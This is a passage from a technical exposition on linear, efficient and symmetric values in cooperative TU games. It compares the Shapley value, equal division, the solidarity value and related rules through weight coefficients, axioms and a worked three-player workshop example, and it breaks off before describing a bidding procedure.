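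The condition for ES is much odder. The player must earn nothing alone, and every larger coalition it joins must be worth n − 1 times the average stand-alone worth of the other members. ES gives such a player 0, but it is hard to see why anyone would start from this condition. The generalised axiom works for every rule because the definition of a null player already contains that rule's shares. The axiom helps us compare rules but gives no independent reason to choose one.

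In *On some decisive players for linear efficient and symmetric values*, Chameni Nembua and Miamo Wendji (2017) also tried defining a null player as one who contributes nothing in the rescaled game. This works less well when some weights are 0. Under ED, for example, all players are null whenever v(N) = 0.

The Shapley value can give 0 to a player who isn't null. In one example, player 1 earns nothing alone, raises the coalition's worth by 3 when joining player 2, lowers it by 3 when joining player 3, and leaves it unchanged when joining both. These contributions cancel, so player 1 gets 0.

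Their most useful result here is that two LES values are identical if, for some fixed list of shares, they always give the same amount to the players who are null for that list. This holds for the Shapley shares in particular, so we can identify any LES value from what it gives to ordinary null players.

### How much of each dividend outsiders get

Let A be a coalition of size a, smaller than the whole group. In the unanimity game u_A, the Shapley value gives each member 1/a and each outsider 0, while ED gives everyone 1/n. An LES value has only one free number here, because the payoffs add up to 1. It must therefore be a combination of these two divisions:

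(1 − ε_a)·Shapley + ε_a·ED.

Feys uses these numbers ε_1, …, ε_{n−1} as coordinates for the whole family. Each ε_a may be negative or larger than 1. An outsider gets ε_a/n, and a member gets (1 − ε_a)/a + ε_a/n.

A null player belongs to no coalition with a nonzero dividend, so it receives a fraction ε_a/n of the dividend of each coalition of size a. In the workshop game, the owner alone has a dividend of 12 and the owner and salesman together have a dividend of 18, so player 3, the null player, gets 4ε_1 + 6ε_2.

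Casajus (2012), in *Solidarity and fair taxation in TU games*, had already described the same coefficients as tax rates. For each dividend, the members pay tax on their Shapley payoffs at the rate ε_a, and all n players, including those members, share the revenue equally. The rates are all 0 for the Shapley value and all 1 for ED, while ES has ε_1 = 0 and every other rate equal to 1. Casajus also describes Chameni Nembua's sharing as a tax on marginal contributions at the rate 1 − α(s), but its revenue goes only to the players who have already joined the coalition.

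For the ENSC value, ε_a = 1 − a, so the rates are 0, −1, −2 and so on. When a coalition's dividend is positive, a negative rate takes from outsiders and gives to members, which is why player 3 gets −6 in the workshop game. A negative rate doesn't always hurt null players, because dividends can also be negative. If a fourth player without a vote joins the earlier majority game, where each pair of voters has a dividend of 1 and all three voters together have −2, that player gets (3ε_2 − 2ε_3)/4. Under the ENSC value this is (−3 + 4)/4 = 1/4, the same as under ED.

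We can also start from a principle about null players and look for the matching rule. Casajus gives the example of paying outsiders half as much as members in every unanimity game. The rates are then ε_a = n/(n + a), and the workshop payoffs are 13.2, 10.2 and 6.6. The weights b are 1/10 and 2/5, and few readers would guess the principle from them. The solidarity value, by contrast, has simple shares of 1/s, but Casajus found no "nice" expression for its tax rates.

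### From weights to egalitarian coefficients

To convert the weights into coefficients, compare a member i of A with an outsider j in the game u_A. Their payoffs differ by (1 − ε_a)/a. The previous section's formula for the difference between two payoffs adds up comparisons over all coalitions S that contain neither player. Adding j to S never completes A, because i is missing. Adding i completes A if S already contains the other a − 1 members. There are C(n − a − 1, t − a) such coalitions with t − 1 players, so

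(1 − ε_a)/a = the sum over t = a, …, n − 1 of C(n − a − 1, t − a) · [(t − 1)!(n − t − 1)!/(n − 1)!] · b(t).

Multiplying by a and cancelling factorials gives

1 − ε_a = [1/C(n − 1, a)] · the sum over t = a, …, n − 1 of C(t − 1, a − 1)·b(t).

Driessen and Radzik obtain an equivalent sum for the payoffs of the members of A, which is a weighted average of the weights for sizes a and above. If we leave out one outsider and line up the other n − 1 players at random, the probability that the last member of A stands in place t is C(t − 1, a − 1)/C(n − 1, a). These probabilities are the factors in the sum, so 1 − ε_a is the average weight at the point where A becomes complete.

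With four players, the solidarity weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The formula gives

- 1 − ε_1 = (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, so ε_1 = 23/36
- 1 − ε_2 = (1/3 + 2·1/4)/3 = 5/18, so ε_2 = 13/18
- 1 − ε_3 = 1/4, so ε_3 = 3/4

Feys derives these values directly from the definition of the solidarity value. A null player therefore gets a little more of a large coalition's dividend than of a small one's.

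The formula also confirms that only the Shapley value gives null players zero in every game. For a rule to do this, all its coefficients must be 0, which forces the weights to be 1, one after another, from b(n − 1) down to b(1). Other rules can give null players zero in some games, since a rule whose first k coefficients are 0 equals the Shapley value on all k-additive games.

### Measuring the distance between rules

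Feys also uses the coefficients to measure how far apart two rules are. For each unanimity game, take the difference between the two rules' payoffs to each player, square it, and add up the squares. The sum over all unanimity games is the squared distance. For two LES values it equals

the sum over a = 1, …, n − 1 of C(n, a)·(1/a − 1/n)·(difference in ε_a)².

With four players, the factors in front of the squares are 3, 3/2 and 1/3, so the coefficient for single players counts most.

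Each mixture of the Shapley value and ED has the same coefficient at every size, so the mixtures form a straight line in this geometry. Feys finds the point on the line nearest to a given rule, then calculates the share of the rule's squared distance from the Shapley value that lies along the line. This share, called R² as in statistics, is the square of the coefficients' mean divided by the mean of their squares, with both means weighted by the factors above. It is 100% for a rule on the line.

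With four players, Feys gets 99.6% for the solidarity value, whose nearest mixture contains 39/58 of ED, and 37.9% for ES, whose nearest mixture contains 11/29 of ED. The same formula gives 34.3% for the ENSC value, but its nearest mixture has an ED coefficient of −13/29, which puts that mixture on the opposite side of the Shapley value from ED.

In three-player games, the nearest mixture to the solidarity value is 40% Shapley and 60% ED. In the workshop game, this mixture gives (14.4, 9.6, 6), while the solidarity value gives about (14.3, 9.3, 6.3). The nearest mixture to ES is 80% Shapley and 20% ED. It gives (18.8, 9.2, 2), a poor approximation of the ES allocation (18, 6, 6), especially for player 3.

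Feys proves that R² tends to 100% for both ES and the solidarity value as the number of players grows. For ES, R² is 53.4% with five players and 93.2% with ten. For the solidarity value, the gap between R² and 100% shrinks from 0.4 percentage points with four players to about 0.04 with twelve.

ES and ED can still allocate very different amounts in large games. With 20 players, the nearest mixture to ES is 99.97% ED. Suppose one of the 20 earns 100 alone and the others add nothing. ES gives this player all 100, while the mixture gives it about 5. This difference has little effect on the measure because every coalition's dividend has equal importance, and only 20 of the more than one million coalitions consist of a single player.

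Feys shows that his distance is the same for every basis that is orthonormal in his inner product, meaning that the games in the basis have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. But the unanimity games are orthonormal in this inner product by definition, so the result doesn't justify choosing them.

We could just as well use the games in which one coalition is worth 1 and all others 0. Miamo Wendji (2017), in *Matrix representation of TU-games for Linear Efficient and Symmetric values*, works out how each weight affects the payoffs in both kinds of game. When we sum the squared payoff differences over the single-coalition games, (difference in b(t))² has the coefficient n/[t(n − t)·C(n, t)]. With four players, R² is then 96.9% for the solidarity value but only 1.8% for ES. As the number of players grows, these figures tend to 90% and 50% respectively, not to 100%.

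The solidarity value is closer to the line than ES under both measures, so this comparison is less sensitive to the choice of basis than the percentages are. For a practical comparison, it would make more sense to weight games by how often they occur in the application, since two rules can be far apart on games that never arise there.

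## What monotonicity, covariance and duality require of the weights

Excluding a rule like the one with weights 10/3 and −10/3 takes a requirement beyond linearity, efficiency and symmetry. Several well-known requirements turn into short conditions on b. Most of the proofs use the formula that starts from equal division and corrects it size by size,

φᵢ(v) = v(N)/n + (1/n) · the sum over s = 1, …, n − 1 of b(s)·Dᵢ(s),

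where Dᵢ(s) is the mean worth of the size-s coalitions with player i minus the mean worth of those without i.

### Useful players and stronger coalitions

Player i is at least as desirable as player j if v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither. The desirability axiom then requires that i receive at least as much as j. Casajus credits the axiom to Maschler and Peleg (1966).

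An LES value satisfies desirability exactly when b(1), …, b(n − 1) are all at least 0. Player i's payoff minus player j's is a sum of terms v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}), each multiplied by b(s + 1) and a positive number. If no weight is negative and i is at least as desirable as j, this sum can't be negative. Conversely, if some b(s) is negative, desirability fails in a game where one coalition of size s that contains i but not j is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, because i is at least as desirable as j but gets less.

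Coalitional monotonicity requires that when only one coalition's worth rises, none of its members lose. If the worth of a coalition T with s < n players rises by 1, each member's payoff changes by b(s)/[n·C(n − 1, s − 1)], because each player belongs to C(n − 1, s − 1) coalitions of that size. If T is the whole group, everyone gains 1/n. The requirement is therefore met exactly when no weight is negative, which is again the same condition, so the two requirements are equivalent for LES values. Under the weights 10/3 and −10/3, if the owner and the salesman could earn 31 as a pair and the whole group still earned 30, the owner and the salesman would each lose 5/9 and player 3 would gain 10/9.

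In the workshop game, the owner is at least as desirable as the salesman, who is at least as desirable as player 3. Every LES value with positive weights therefore ranks them in this order. In other games, these values can disagree. For example, if player 1 earns 3 more than player 2 when each is alone, but 4 less when each is paired with player 3, the Shapley value gives player 2 more and the solidarity value gives player 1 more. In *Ordinal equivalence of values and Pigou-Dalton transfers in TU-games*, Chameni Nembua and Demsou (2013) characterise the LES values that agree on the ranking of the players in every game.

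Desirability is harder to recognise from the tax rates ε_a. The gap between a member's and an outsider's payoff in u_A is (1 − ε_a)/a. Casajus proved that desirability holds exactly when these gaps, their differences (each gap minus the gap for the next larger size), the differences of those differences, and so on are all non-negative. This is because the last difference that starts at size a is b(a) times a positive factor. Under desirability, if the rate reaches 1 at some size, it must stay at 1 for all larger sizes, because 1 − ε_a is an average of the weights from b(a) upwards, and non-negative weights with an average of 0 are all 0.

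### Income that a player brings along

Suppose the owner also has a rent of 6, which she brings to every coalition she joins. Covariance requires her payoff to rise by 6 and everyone else's to stay the same. It also requires payoffs to scale with worth, but linearity already ensures this.

By linearity, we only need to check the game in which player i adds 1 to every coalition they join and the others add nothing. Here Dᵢ(s) = 1 for every size s, so player i gets [1 + b(1) + … + b(n − 1)]/n. This equals 1 exactly when the n − 1 weights average 1, and the other players then get 0 each.

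If the weights have some other average, a player keeps that fraction of its fixed income, and all n players share the rest equally. The solidarity weights for three players average 5/12, so the owner would keep 2.5 of her rent and all three would split the remaining 3.5. She would gain 11/3 in total, and the other two would gain 7/6 each. That may suit a household that pools its income, but business partners would probably object to sharing one partner's unrelated rent.

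Covariance also affects what happens when the players divide a total in stages. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2025) studies composition up, which requires that dividing in stages give the same payoffs as dividing the whole total at once. Suppose the workshop first expects to earn 24. ES gives payoffs of 16, 4 and 4. When the total turns out to be 30, the players subtract from each coalition's worth what its members have already received and apply ES to the remaining game. Each gets another 2, so they end with 18, 6 and 6, as they would if they divided the 30 at once. With the solidarity value, the owner gets about 16.9 in two stages and 14.3 in one. Funaki and colleagues prove that the only LES values that satisfy composition up are the covariant ones and equal division.

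If a covariant LES value uses only v(N) and the stand-alone worths, then b(2) to b(n − 1) are 0, so b(1) must be n − 1 and the value is ES. *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025) contrasts this with two axioms about changes in v(N), which lead to proportional division. That rule uses the same worths but isn't linear.

### What a coalition earns and what the others would lose

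The dual game v* assigns to each coalition the amount that the whole group would lose without it:

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S).

In the dual of the workshop game, the owner alone is worth 30, the salesman 18 and player 3 nothing. A value is self-dual if it always gives the same payoffs in a game v and its dual v*. The players then don't need to argue about whether to start from what a coalition can earn or what it can withhold.

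In the dual game v*, a coalition of size s with player i is worth v(N) minus the original worth of its complement, which has size n − s and excludes i. So Dᵢ(s) in v* equals Dᵢ(n − s) in v. A rule therefore gives the same payoffs in the dual game as it would in the original game with its weights reversed. Since different weight sequences give different values, an LES value is self-dual exactly when b(s) = b(n − s) for every s. Driessen and Radzik take this condition from the 2007 article by Hernández-Lamoneda and colleagues.

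Reversing the weights of ES gives the ENSC value. In the dual of the workshop game, ES gives the players 24, 12 and −6, which are the ENSC payoffs in the original game. With three players, self-duality requires b(1) = b(2), so the Shapley value is the only LES value that satisfies both covariance and self-duality. With four players, other weight sequences also satisfy both, such as 3/4, 3/2, 3/4.

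### Negative payoffs when nobody does harm

A game is monotone if adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. It therefore seems reasonable that no player in such a game should receive a negative payoff. Casajus calls this requirement positivity.

Weights between 0 and 1 are sufficient to keep every player's payoff nonnegative in a monotone game. The weight b(s) is also the share α(s + 1) of their contribution that a newcomer keeps when joining s others. No newcomer's contribution is negative in such a game. If the newcomer keeps a share between 0 and 1, nobody loses anything at any arrival, so no player's average over all orders can be negative. Driessen and Radzik prove the same result by a longer induction.

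They also use a simple game to show that no weight may exceed 1. Choose a player i and a number k from 1 to n − 1. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains at least k players other than i, and 0 if it doesn't. This game is monotone, and i is a null player. Below size k every coalition is worth 0, and above size k every coalition is worth 1. At size k, the coalitions without i are worth 1 and those with i are worth 0. So Dᵢ(k) = −1, all the other differences are 0, and player i gets

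[1 − b(k)]/n,

which is negative if b(k) is above 1.

Weights can be negative even when no payoff in a monotone game is negative. This happens if every newcomer gives its whole contribution in equal parts to the other n − 1 players, including those who have yet to arrive, which makes every weight −1/(n − 1). However, this rule violates desirability. The workshop payoffs are 4.5, 10.5 and 15, so player 3 receives the most despite contributing nothing.

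Radzik and Driessen (2013), in *On a family of values for TU-games generalizing the Shapley value*, combine positivity with desirability, which they call fair treatment. An LES value satisfies both exactly when 0 ≤ b(s) ≤ 1 for every s below n. Casajus adds that if a rule satisfies desirability, it is enough to check positivity for null players. If player i became a null player and the worths of coalitions without i stayed the same, i's payoff would fall by at least 1/n of i's marginal contribution to the whole group. That contribution is nonnegative in a monotone game, so if i gets at least 0 as a null player, i also gets at least 0 in the original game.

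Casajus mistakenly lists the least-square prenucleolus, which makes the coalitions' excesses as equal as possible, among the rules that satisfy positivity. For four players its weights are 3/4, 3/2 and 3/4, and the middle weight is too large for positivity. In the earlier majority game, a fourth player without a vote gets (1 − 3/2)/4 = −1/8.

### Procedural values

Malawski's procedural values, in which newcomers share only with earlier arrivals, are the LES values with all weights between 0 and 1. The earlier arrivals may split their part unequally according to their places in the order. This does not affect the average payoffs, because every player is equally likely to hold each place.

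Malawski characterised these rules by efficiency, symmetry, linearity and two monotonicity postulates: coalitional monotonicity and non-negative payoffs in monotone games. He also showed that dropping coalitional monotonicity amounts to letting newcomers share with later arrivals too. Payoffs in monotone games remain non-negative under this wider sharing.

Every procedural value is a mixture of rules in which each newcomer keeps either everything or nothing. For three players there are four such rules. Two are the Shapley value and equal division. The other two have weights 1, 0, which give workshop payoffs of 14, 8 and 8, and weights 0, 1, which give 17, 11 and 2. So a procedural value can give the owner anything from 10 to 21, the salesman from 8 to 11 and player 3 from 0 to 10. These ranges are still wide, but they exclude most divisions of the 30. Weak monotonicity, a stronger requirement,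 leaves only mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division.

### Social acceptability

Joosten, Peters and Thuijsman proposed a weaker condition in 1994. A value is socially acceptable if, in every unanimity game u_A, the members of A get at least as much as the outsiders and the outsiders get at least 0. In Feys's coordinates, this means every ε_a lies between 0 and 1.

Since each 1 − ε_a is an average of weights, a single weight may lie outside the range from 0 to 1 as long as the averages stay within it. For three players, the conditions are 0 ≤ b(2) ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ b(1) + b(2) ≤ 2. ES meets both, with b(1) = 2 and b(2) = 0. The ENSC value, with b(1) = 0 and b(2) = 2, fails the first. For four players, b(3) must lie between 0 and 1, and both b(2) + 2b(3) and b(1) + b(2) + b(3) must lie between 0 and 3.

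Driessen and Radzik also consider two variants with other test games. One uses games in which a coalition earns something only if it contains no member of A. Members of A prevent a coalition from earning anything, so they should get no more than the other players. A value passes this test exactly when the value with reversed weights is socially acceptable in the original sense, so the ENSC value passes and ES fails.

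In the other variant, a coalition of size s that contains A is worth 1/C(s − 1, a − 1), where a is the size of A. The sum of the weights from b(a) to b(n − 1) must then lie between 0 and (n − a)/a. The solidarity value satisfies this condition, but the Shapley value does not. For example, if players 1 and 2 earn 1 together but the whole group earns only 1/2, the Shapley value gives player 3 a payoff of −1/6. Player 3 halves the worth by joining, so the negative payoff is not a strong objection to the Shapley value.

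Casajus also describes Radzik and Driessen's general acceptability test, which requires that a member's payoff in u_A not rise when A grows, since each member is less productive if success depends on more people. Coalitional monotonicity implies general acceptability because, when A grows, the only worths that change are those of coalitions that contain all the old members but not all the new ones, and these worths fall.

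### Covariance or non-negative payoffs

Covariance requires the weights to average 1, and nonnegative payoffs in monotone games require each weight to be at most 1. Together these conditions force every weight to equal 1, so the Shapley value is the only LES value that satisfies both. Every other covariant LES value has some weight b(k) above 1. It therefore gives the null player a negative payoff in the game where a coalition earns 1 if it contains at least k of the other players and 0 otherwise.

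The table compares the rules for four or more players. "Mixtures" are proper mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division.

| Value | Desirability and coalitional monotonicity | Covariance | Self-duality | No negative payoffs in monotone games | Social acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ED | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mixtures | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
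| Solidarity value | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| ES | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| ENSC value | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Consensus value | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Least-square prenucleolus | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

This is a good argument for the Shapley value because it doesn't assume the null player requirement. But covariance implies part of that requirement. If each player adds a fixed amount to every coalition they join, covariance requires that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Someone who wants to support unproductive members will object to covariance for this reason.

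The argument also depends on games that are not superadditive. If k is at most (n − 1)/2, the test game has two disjoint coalitions that could each earn 1, although the whole group earns only 1. In superadditive games, ES gives every player at least its stand-alone worth, so in a monotone game it can give a negative payoff only if some players would do better apart. If such games never arise, ES combines covariance with non-negative payoffs. Self-duality would still exclude ES, because the test game is superadditive whenever k is at least n/2. The larger sizes therefore still need weights of at most 1, and self-duality extends this limit to the smaller sizes.

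### Rules for any number of players

All these conditions concern a fixed number of players. A rule for groups of any size needs a separate sequence bₙ(1), …, bₙ(n − 1) for each n. Linearity, efficiency and symmetry don't connect these sequences, so a rule could be the Shapley value for three players and equal division for four.

One way to connect them is reduced-game consistency. Suppose player i leaves with its payoff. In the version by Hart and Mas-Colell, a remaining coalition S can still work with i, but must pay i what the rule would give i in the game with only S and i. The worth of S in the reduced game is therefore

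v(S ∪ {i}) − φᵢ(S ∪ {i}, v).

A rule is consistent if the remaining players get the same payoffs in the reduced game as before. If the salesman leaves the workshop with his Shapley payoff of 9, the owner alone is worth 30 − 9 = 21, player 3 alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 21. The Shapley value again gives them 21 and 0. Under ES, the salesman leaves with 6 and the owner's payoff rises from 18 to 22.5 in the reduced game, so ES is not consistent.

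Hart and Mas-Colell showed that a consistent rule must be the Shapley value if it gives each of two players its stand-alone worth plus half of the surplus. If each player instead gets a fraction δ of its stand-alone worth plus half of what remains, the result is the discounted Shapley value, with bₙ(s) = δⁿ⁻ˢ. For positive δ, its consistency follows from that of the Shapley value. If w is the game with worths v(S)/δˢ, the discounted value of v is δⁿ times the Shapley value of w. When one player leaves, the reduced game of v is the reduced game of w with each worth multiplied by δˢ⁺¹. Its discounted value is therefore δⁿ times the Shapley value of the reduced game of w, so the remaining players get the same payoffs as before.

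The solidarity value needs a different reduced game, in which a coalition S works with the departed player with probability (s + 1)/n and without it otherwise. If player 3 leaves the workshop with 19/3, the owner alone is worth (2/3)·9 + (1/3)·12 = 10, the salesman alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 71/3. The two-player solidarity value gives the owner 43/3 and the salesman 28/3, as before.

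The choice of reduced game can therefore determine the rule. Funaki and colleagues show this for a fixed number of players. They turn departed players into null players and require equal gains over stand-alone worth whenever only two players matter. With a reduced game like Hart and Mas-Colell's, the only efficient rule is the Shapley value. If only the full group of remaining players can work with the departed players, and pays them their stand-alone worths, the only efficient rule is ES. If every remaining coalition can work with all the departed players, and pays each one its marginal contribution to the original whole group, the rule is the ENSC value.

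A modified version of Hart and Mas-Colell's potential also connects games of different sizes. For the solidarity value, we can divide each worth v(S) by s + 1, compute the potential P of this new game and all its subgames, and pay each player

v(N)/(n + 1) + P(N) − P(N without i).

In the workshop game, v(N)/(n + 1) is 7.5 and the potential is 41/6. Without player 3 the potential is 8, so player 3 gets 7.5 + 41/6 − 8 = 19/3. Feng's *Modified potential approach to efficient, linear and symmetric values for TU-games* (2010) applies a modified potential to the whole LES family. *A-potential function and a non-cooperative foundation for the solidarity value* (2016) develops one for the solidarity value.

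## Mixing the Shapley value with equal division

A rule that gives every coalition size below n the same weight c is a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division. In the formula that starts from equal division, each correction is then c times the Shapley value's correction, so

φᵢ(v) = c·Shᵢ(v) + (1 − c)·v(N)/n.

For c between 0 and 1, these rules are the egalitarian Shapley values, which Joosten introduced in his 1996 dissertation. In the workshop game, they give 10 + 11c to the owner, 10 − c to the salesman and 10 − 10c to player 3, who contributes nothing.

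| c | Owner | Salesman | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 18.25 | 9.25 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 15.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 12.75 | 9.75 | 7.5 |
| 0 (ED) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A null player gets (1 − c)·v(N)/n, whatever the other players can earn in smaller coalitions. The salesman gains slightly as c falls, because his Shapley payoff is just below the average. Compared with the Shapley value, the owner therefore loses the sum of player 3's payoff and the salesman's small gain.

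*Weakly monotonic solutions for cooperative games* (Casajus and Huettner, 2014) describes the mixtures as a flat tax. The tax rate ε_a is 1 − c for every coalition size. With c = 1/2, the owner pays 10.5, the salesman pays 4.5, and each of the three players receives 5. With three or more players, the mixtures are the only LES values that can be computed from the Shapley payoffs alone.

### Null players and nullifying players

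A player is nullifying if every coalition containing it is worth 0. *Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) shows that equal division is the only LES value that gives nullifying players 0. This theorem mirrors Shapley's, with nullifying players in place of null players. The discussion paper *Null or Zero Players* (van den Brink, 2004) calls nullifying players "zero players" and uses auction games to illustrate the contrast with null players.

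The proof uses the games in which one coalition T is worth x and all others are worth 0. If T is not the whole group, every outsider is nullifying, because a coalition that contains an outsider can't be T, so the outsiders get 0. The members of T are interchangeable and have a total of 0 to divide, so they each get 0 too. If T is the whole group, everyone gets x/n. Adding up these games gives each player v(N)/n.

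Shapley's proof has the same structure but uses unanimity games, in which players outside the defining coalition are null. *Combining the Shapley value and the equal division solution* (van den Brink and Funaki, 2025) reviews several other results obtained by changing the basis and keeping similar axioms. *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) adds dummifying players, who lead to equal surplus division.

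The premises of the two theorems are not equally informative as principles of fairness. The whole group contains every player, so a nullifying player reduces v(N) to 0, and the nullifying player axiom applies only when there is nothing to divide. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 30 together, and every other coalition earns 0 because player 3 spoils any work he joins. The Shapley value gives (5, 5, −10), so player 3 compensates the others, whereas equal division gives everyone 0. As a principle of fairness, the axiom exempts people from paying for the harm they do, which gives little reason to split the workshop's 30 equally. Equal division follows only because linearity extends this judgement to productive games, so the axiom is mostly a technical condition that singles out equal division.

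The null player axiom does apply to productive groups. Its requirement that player 3 get nothing from the workshop's 30 is a substantial claim about fairness. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* cites the philosophers John Rawls and Amartya Sen for the view that people's claims need not depend on what they produce. It adds that the axiom would justify excluding unemployed people from social security. A society could pay people by contribution first and redistribute afterwards, but the final payoffs would then violate the axiom, as the mixtures do.

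Equal division has a better defence that doesn't need additivity. Van den Brink also considered requiring that a player's payoff stay the same when we add a game in which that player is nullifying. Adding such a game changes only the worths of coalitions without the player, so the requirement means that a player's payoff depends only on the worths of the coalitions that include the player.

Together with efficiency and symmetry, this implies equal division. The proof is by induction on the number of coalitions smaller than N whose worth isn't 0. If there are none, everyone gets v(N)/n by efficiency and symmetry. Otherwise, suppose the result holds whenever there are fewer such coalitions. A player outside one of these coalitions keeps the same payoff if we set that coalition's worth to 0, so this player gets v(N)/n. Players who belong to all of these coalitions are interchangeable, since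 any coalition that contains one of them but not another is worth 0. They split the remainder equally, so each also gets v(N)/n.

How convincing this is depends on whether other people's alternatives should count. If the salesman and player 3 could earn 12 without the owner, her Shapley payoff would fall from 21 to 17 because they need her less. Under van den Brink's requirement, her payoff can't change. He also proved a version with a monotonicity condition, under which a player's payoff never falls if no coalition containing that player becomes worth less. He calls it coalitional monotonicity, but it is much stronger than the condition of that name in the previous section, because it applies however the worths of all other coalitions change.

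### The total and one's own contributions

Young's condition on marginal contributions excludes all mixtures with c below 1, since these also depend on v(N). Van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, argue that payoffs should be allowed to depend on this total. Under Young's strong monotonicity, a player whose contributions stay the same can't receive less even if the group goes from dividing a surplus of 100 to paying a cost of 100.

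Suppose, then, that a player's payoff may depend on v(N) and its own marginal contributions, but on nothing else. In the general formula for LES values, each coalition S without player i contributes a positive factor times

b(s + 1)·v(S ∪ {i}) − b(s)·v(S) = b(s + 1)·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + [b(s + 1) − b(s)]·v(S).

The last term depends on what S earns without i. To see that it must vanish, take a coalition T without i, of a size t between 1 and n − 2, and raise the worths of T and T ∪ {i} by 1. All of i's marginal contributions stay the same, and so does v(N). But i's payoff changes by

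[t!(n − t − 1)!/n!] · [b(t + 1) − b(t)].

This must be 0, so b(1), …, b(n − 1) are all equal. If T has n − 1 players, T ∪ {i} is the whole group and v(N) also changes, so the condition doesn't apply. It therefore doesn't restrict the difference between b(n − 1) = c and b(n) = 1.

Suppose that in the workshop, the worth of the salesman alone and the worth of the salesman and player 3 together both rise to 6. Player 3 still contributes nothing and the total is still 30, so every mixture of the Shapley value and equal division gives player 3 the same payoff as before. But player 3's payoff falls from 6 to 4 under ES, and from 19/3 to 37/6 under the solidarity value.

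*Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) reaches the same family by a different route. Its axiom concerns two games w and u with the same total, in both of which player i is null. Adding w to any game v must give i the same payoff as adding u. This is equivalent to dependence on the total and one's own contributions, because if two games agree on both, player i is null in their difference and the difference has a total of 0. With linearity, efficiency, symmetry and at least three players, the axiom gives exactly the rules with constant weights, and c can be any real number. (The article uses α for the share of equal division, so its α is 1 − c. Van den Brink and colleagues use α for c.)

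When the total is positive, null players get a negative payoff if c is above 1 and more than an equal share if c is below 0. In the workshop, for example, c = 3/2 gives the payoffs (26.5, 8.5, −5). The earlier rule under which newcomers give away their whole contribution is the case c = −1/2 for three players. This range of c is too wide for a family meant to balance contribution and equality. Additivity can't replace linearity here either, since the article gives an additive but discontinuous rule that satisfies the other axioms and isn't in the family.

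Weak monotonicity restores the limits. It requires that a player's payoff not fall if neither v(N) nor any of the player's marginal contributions falls. Van den Brink and colleagues proved that a linear, efficient and symmetric rule satisfies it exactly when it is an egalitarian Shapley value. We already know that the weights are constant, because weak monotonicity applies in both directions when the total and the contributions are equal. The limits on c follow from two comparisons:

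- Raise the worth of one coalition that contains i, other than the whole group. This raises one of i's marginal contributions and leaves the total unchanged. The payoff changes by a positive multiple of c, so c can't be negative.
- Compare a game with total 1 in which i is null with the game in which every coalition is worth 0. The null player gets (1 − c)/n in one and 0 in the other, so c can't exceed 1.

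*Null player neutrality in TU-games* states that neither its neutrality axiom nor weak monotonicity implies the other. This is wrong because the two-way argument shows that weak monotonicity implies neutrality, even for nonlinear rules.

### Monotonicity in place of linearity

Linearity was the most disputed of the three basic axioms, so it matters whether the mixtures can be characterized without it. For three or more players, Van den Brink and colleagues replaced it with a weak form of covariance. This axiom requires that if one player adds a fixed income to every coalition they join, the payoffs of all the other players change equally. Casajus and Huettner then showed in 2014 that efficiency, symmetry and weak monotonicity are enough to characterize the mixtures.

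We can see how this works in games where each player adds a fixed income to every coalition. Let the incomes add up to V. A player with income x gets a payoff h(x, V) that depends only on x and V, and equal treatment makes h the same for all players. Let k(x) = h(x, V) − h(0, V) be the part due to the player's own income. Now compare a game in which three players have incomes x, y and z with one in which they have x + y, 0 and z. If everyone else has the same income in both games, efficiency requires

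k(x) + k(y) = k(x + y).

An additive function that never decreases is linear, so k(x) = c·x. The slope c can't depend on V, because otherwise some increase in V would reduce the payoff of a player with a large enough positive or negative income. So the payoffs in these games are those of a mixture, even though we never assumed linearity.

The argument works only with at least three players. With two, we could divide the total worth equally and then transfer half the difference between the players' stand-alone worths, up to a maximum of 5, to the player with the higher stand-alone worth. This rule is efficient, symmetric and weakly monotonic, but the cap makes it nonlinear.

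The 2014 theorem also corrects a detail in the earlier article for larger groups. Van den Brink and colleagues had argued that linearity was independent of the other axioms, citing a rule that uses the Shapley value for totals up to 10 and equal division above 10. That rule isn't weakly monotonic, because in a three-player group, a player who produces everything gets 10 when the total is 10 but 11/3 when it rises to 11.

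Other monotonicity conditions can replace linearity in the same way. Combined with efficiency and symmetry, they lead to equal division, ES, the ENSC value and mixtures of these with the Shapley value. With three players, however, one condition based on a player's contributions and the group's surplus over stand-alone worths admits non-linear rules.

### Null players in productive groups

In *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values*, Casajus and Huettner (2013) assume a minimum guarantee instead of monotonicity. They require that a null player never receive a negative payoff if v(N) is at least 0, and prove that the egalitarian Shapley values are again the only values that satisfy this condition together with efficiency, additivity and desirability.

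When v(N) = 0, the guarantee applies to both v and −v, so a null player must get exactly 0. If player i is an outsider in two unanimity games, then i is null in their difference, which assigns 0 to the grand coalition. Player i therefore gets 0 in the difference and, by linearity, the same payoff in both games. The outsiders' share is thus the same for every coalition size, which makes the weights constant. The guarantee then implies c ≤ 1, and desirability implies c ≥ 0.

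In the previous section, desirability and non-negative payoffs in monotone games allowed every sequence of weights between 0 and 1. The new guarantee excludes most of these sequences because it also covers games in which larger coalitions can earn less. Suppose player 1 earns 6 alone and 6 with player 3, while every other coalition earns 0. Player 3 is null and the total is 0, but the solidarity value gives player 3 a payoff of −1/6. This game is not monotone, so someone who cares only about monotone games has no reason to object to that payoff, or therefore to prefer the mixtures.

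### Bidding for the right to propose

The same payoffs can come from self-interested bargaining. Van den Brink and colleagues adapted a procedure that Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein had designed for the Shapley value in 2001. It works as follows:

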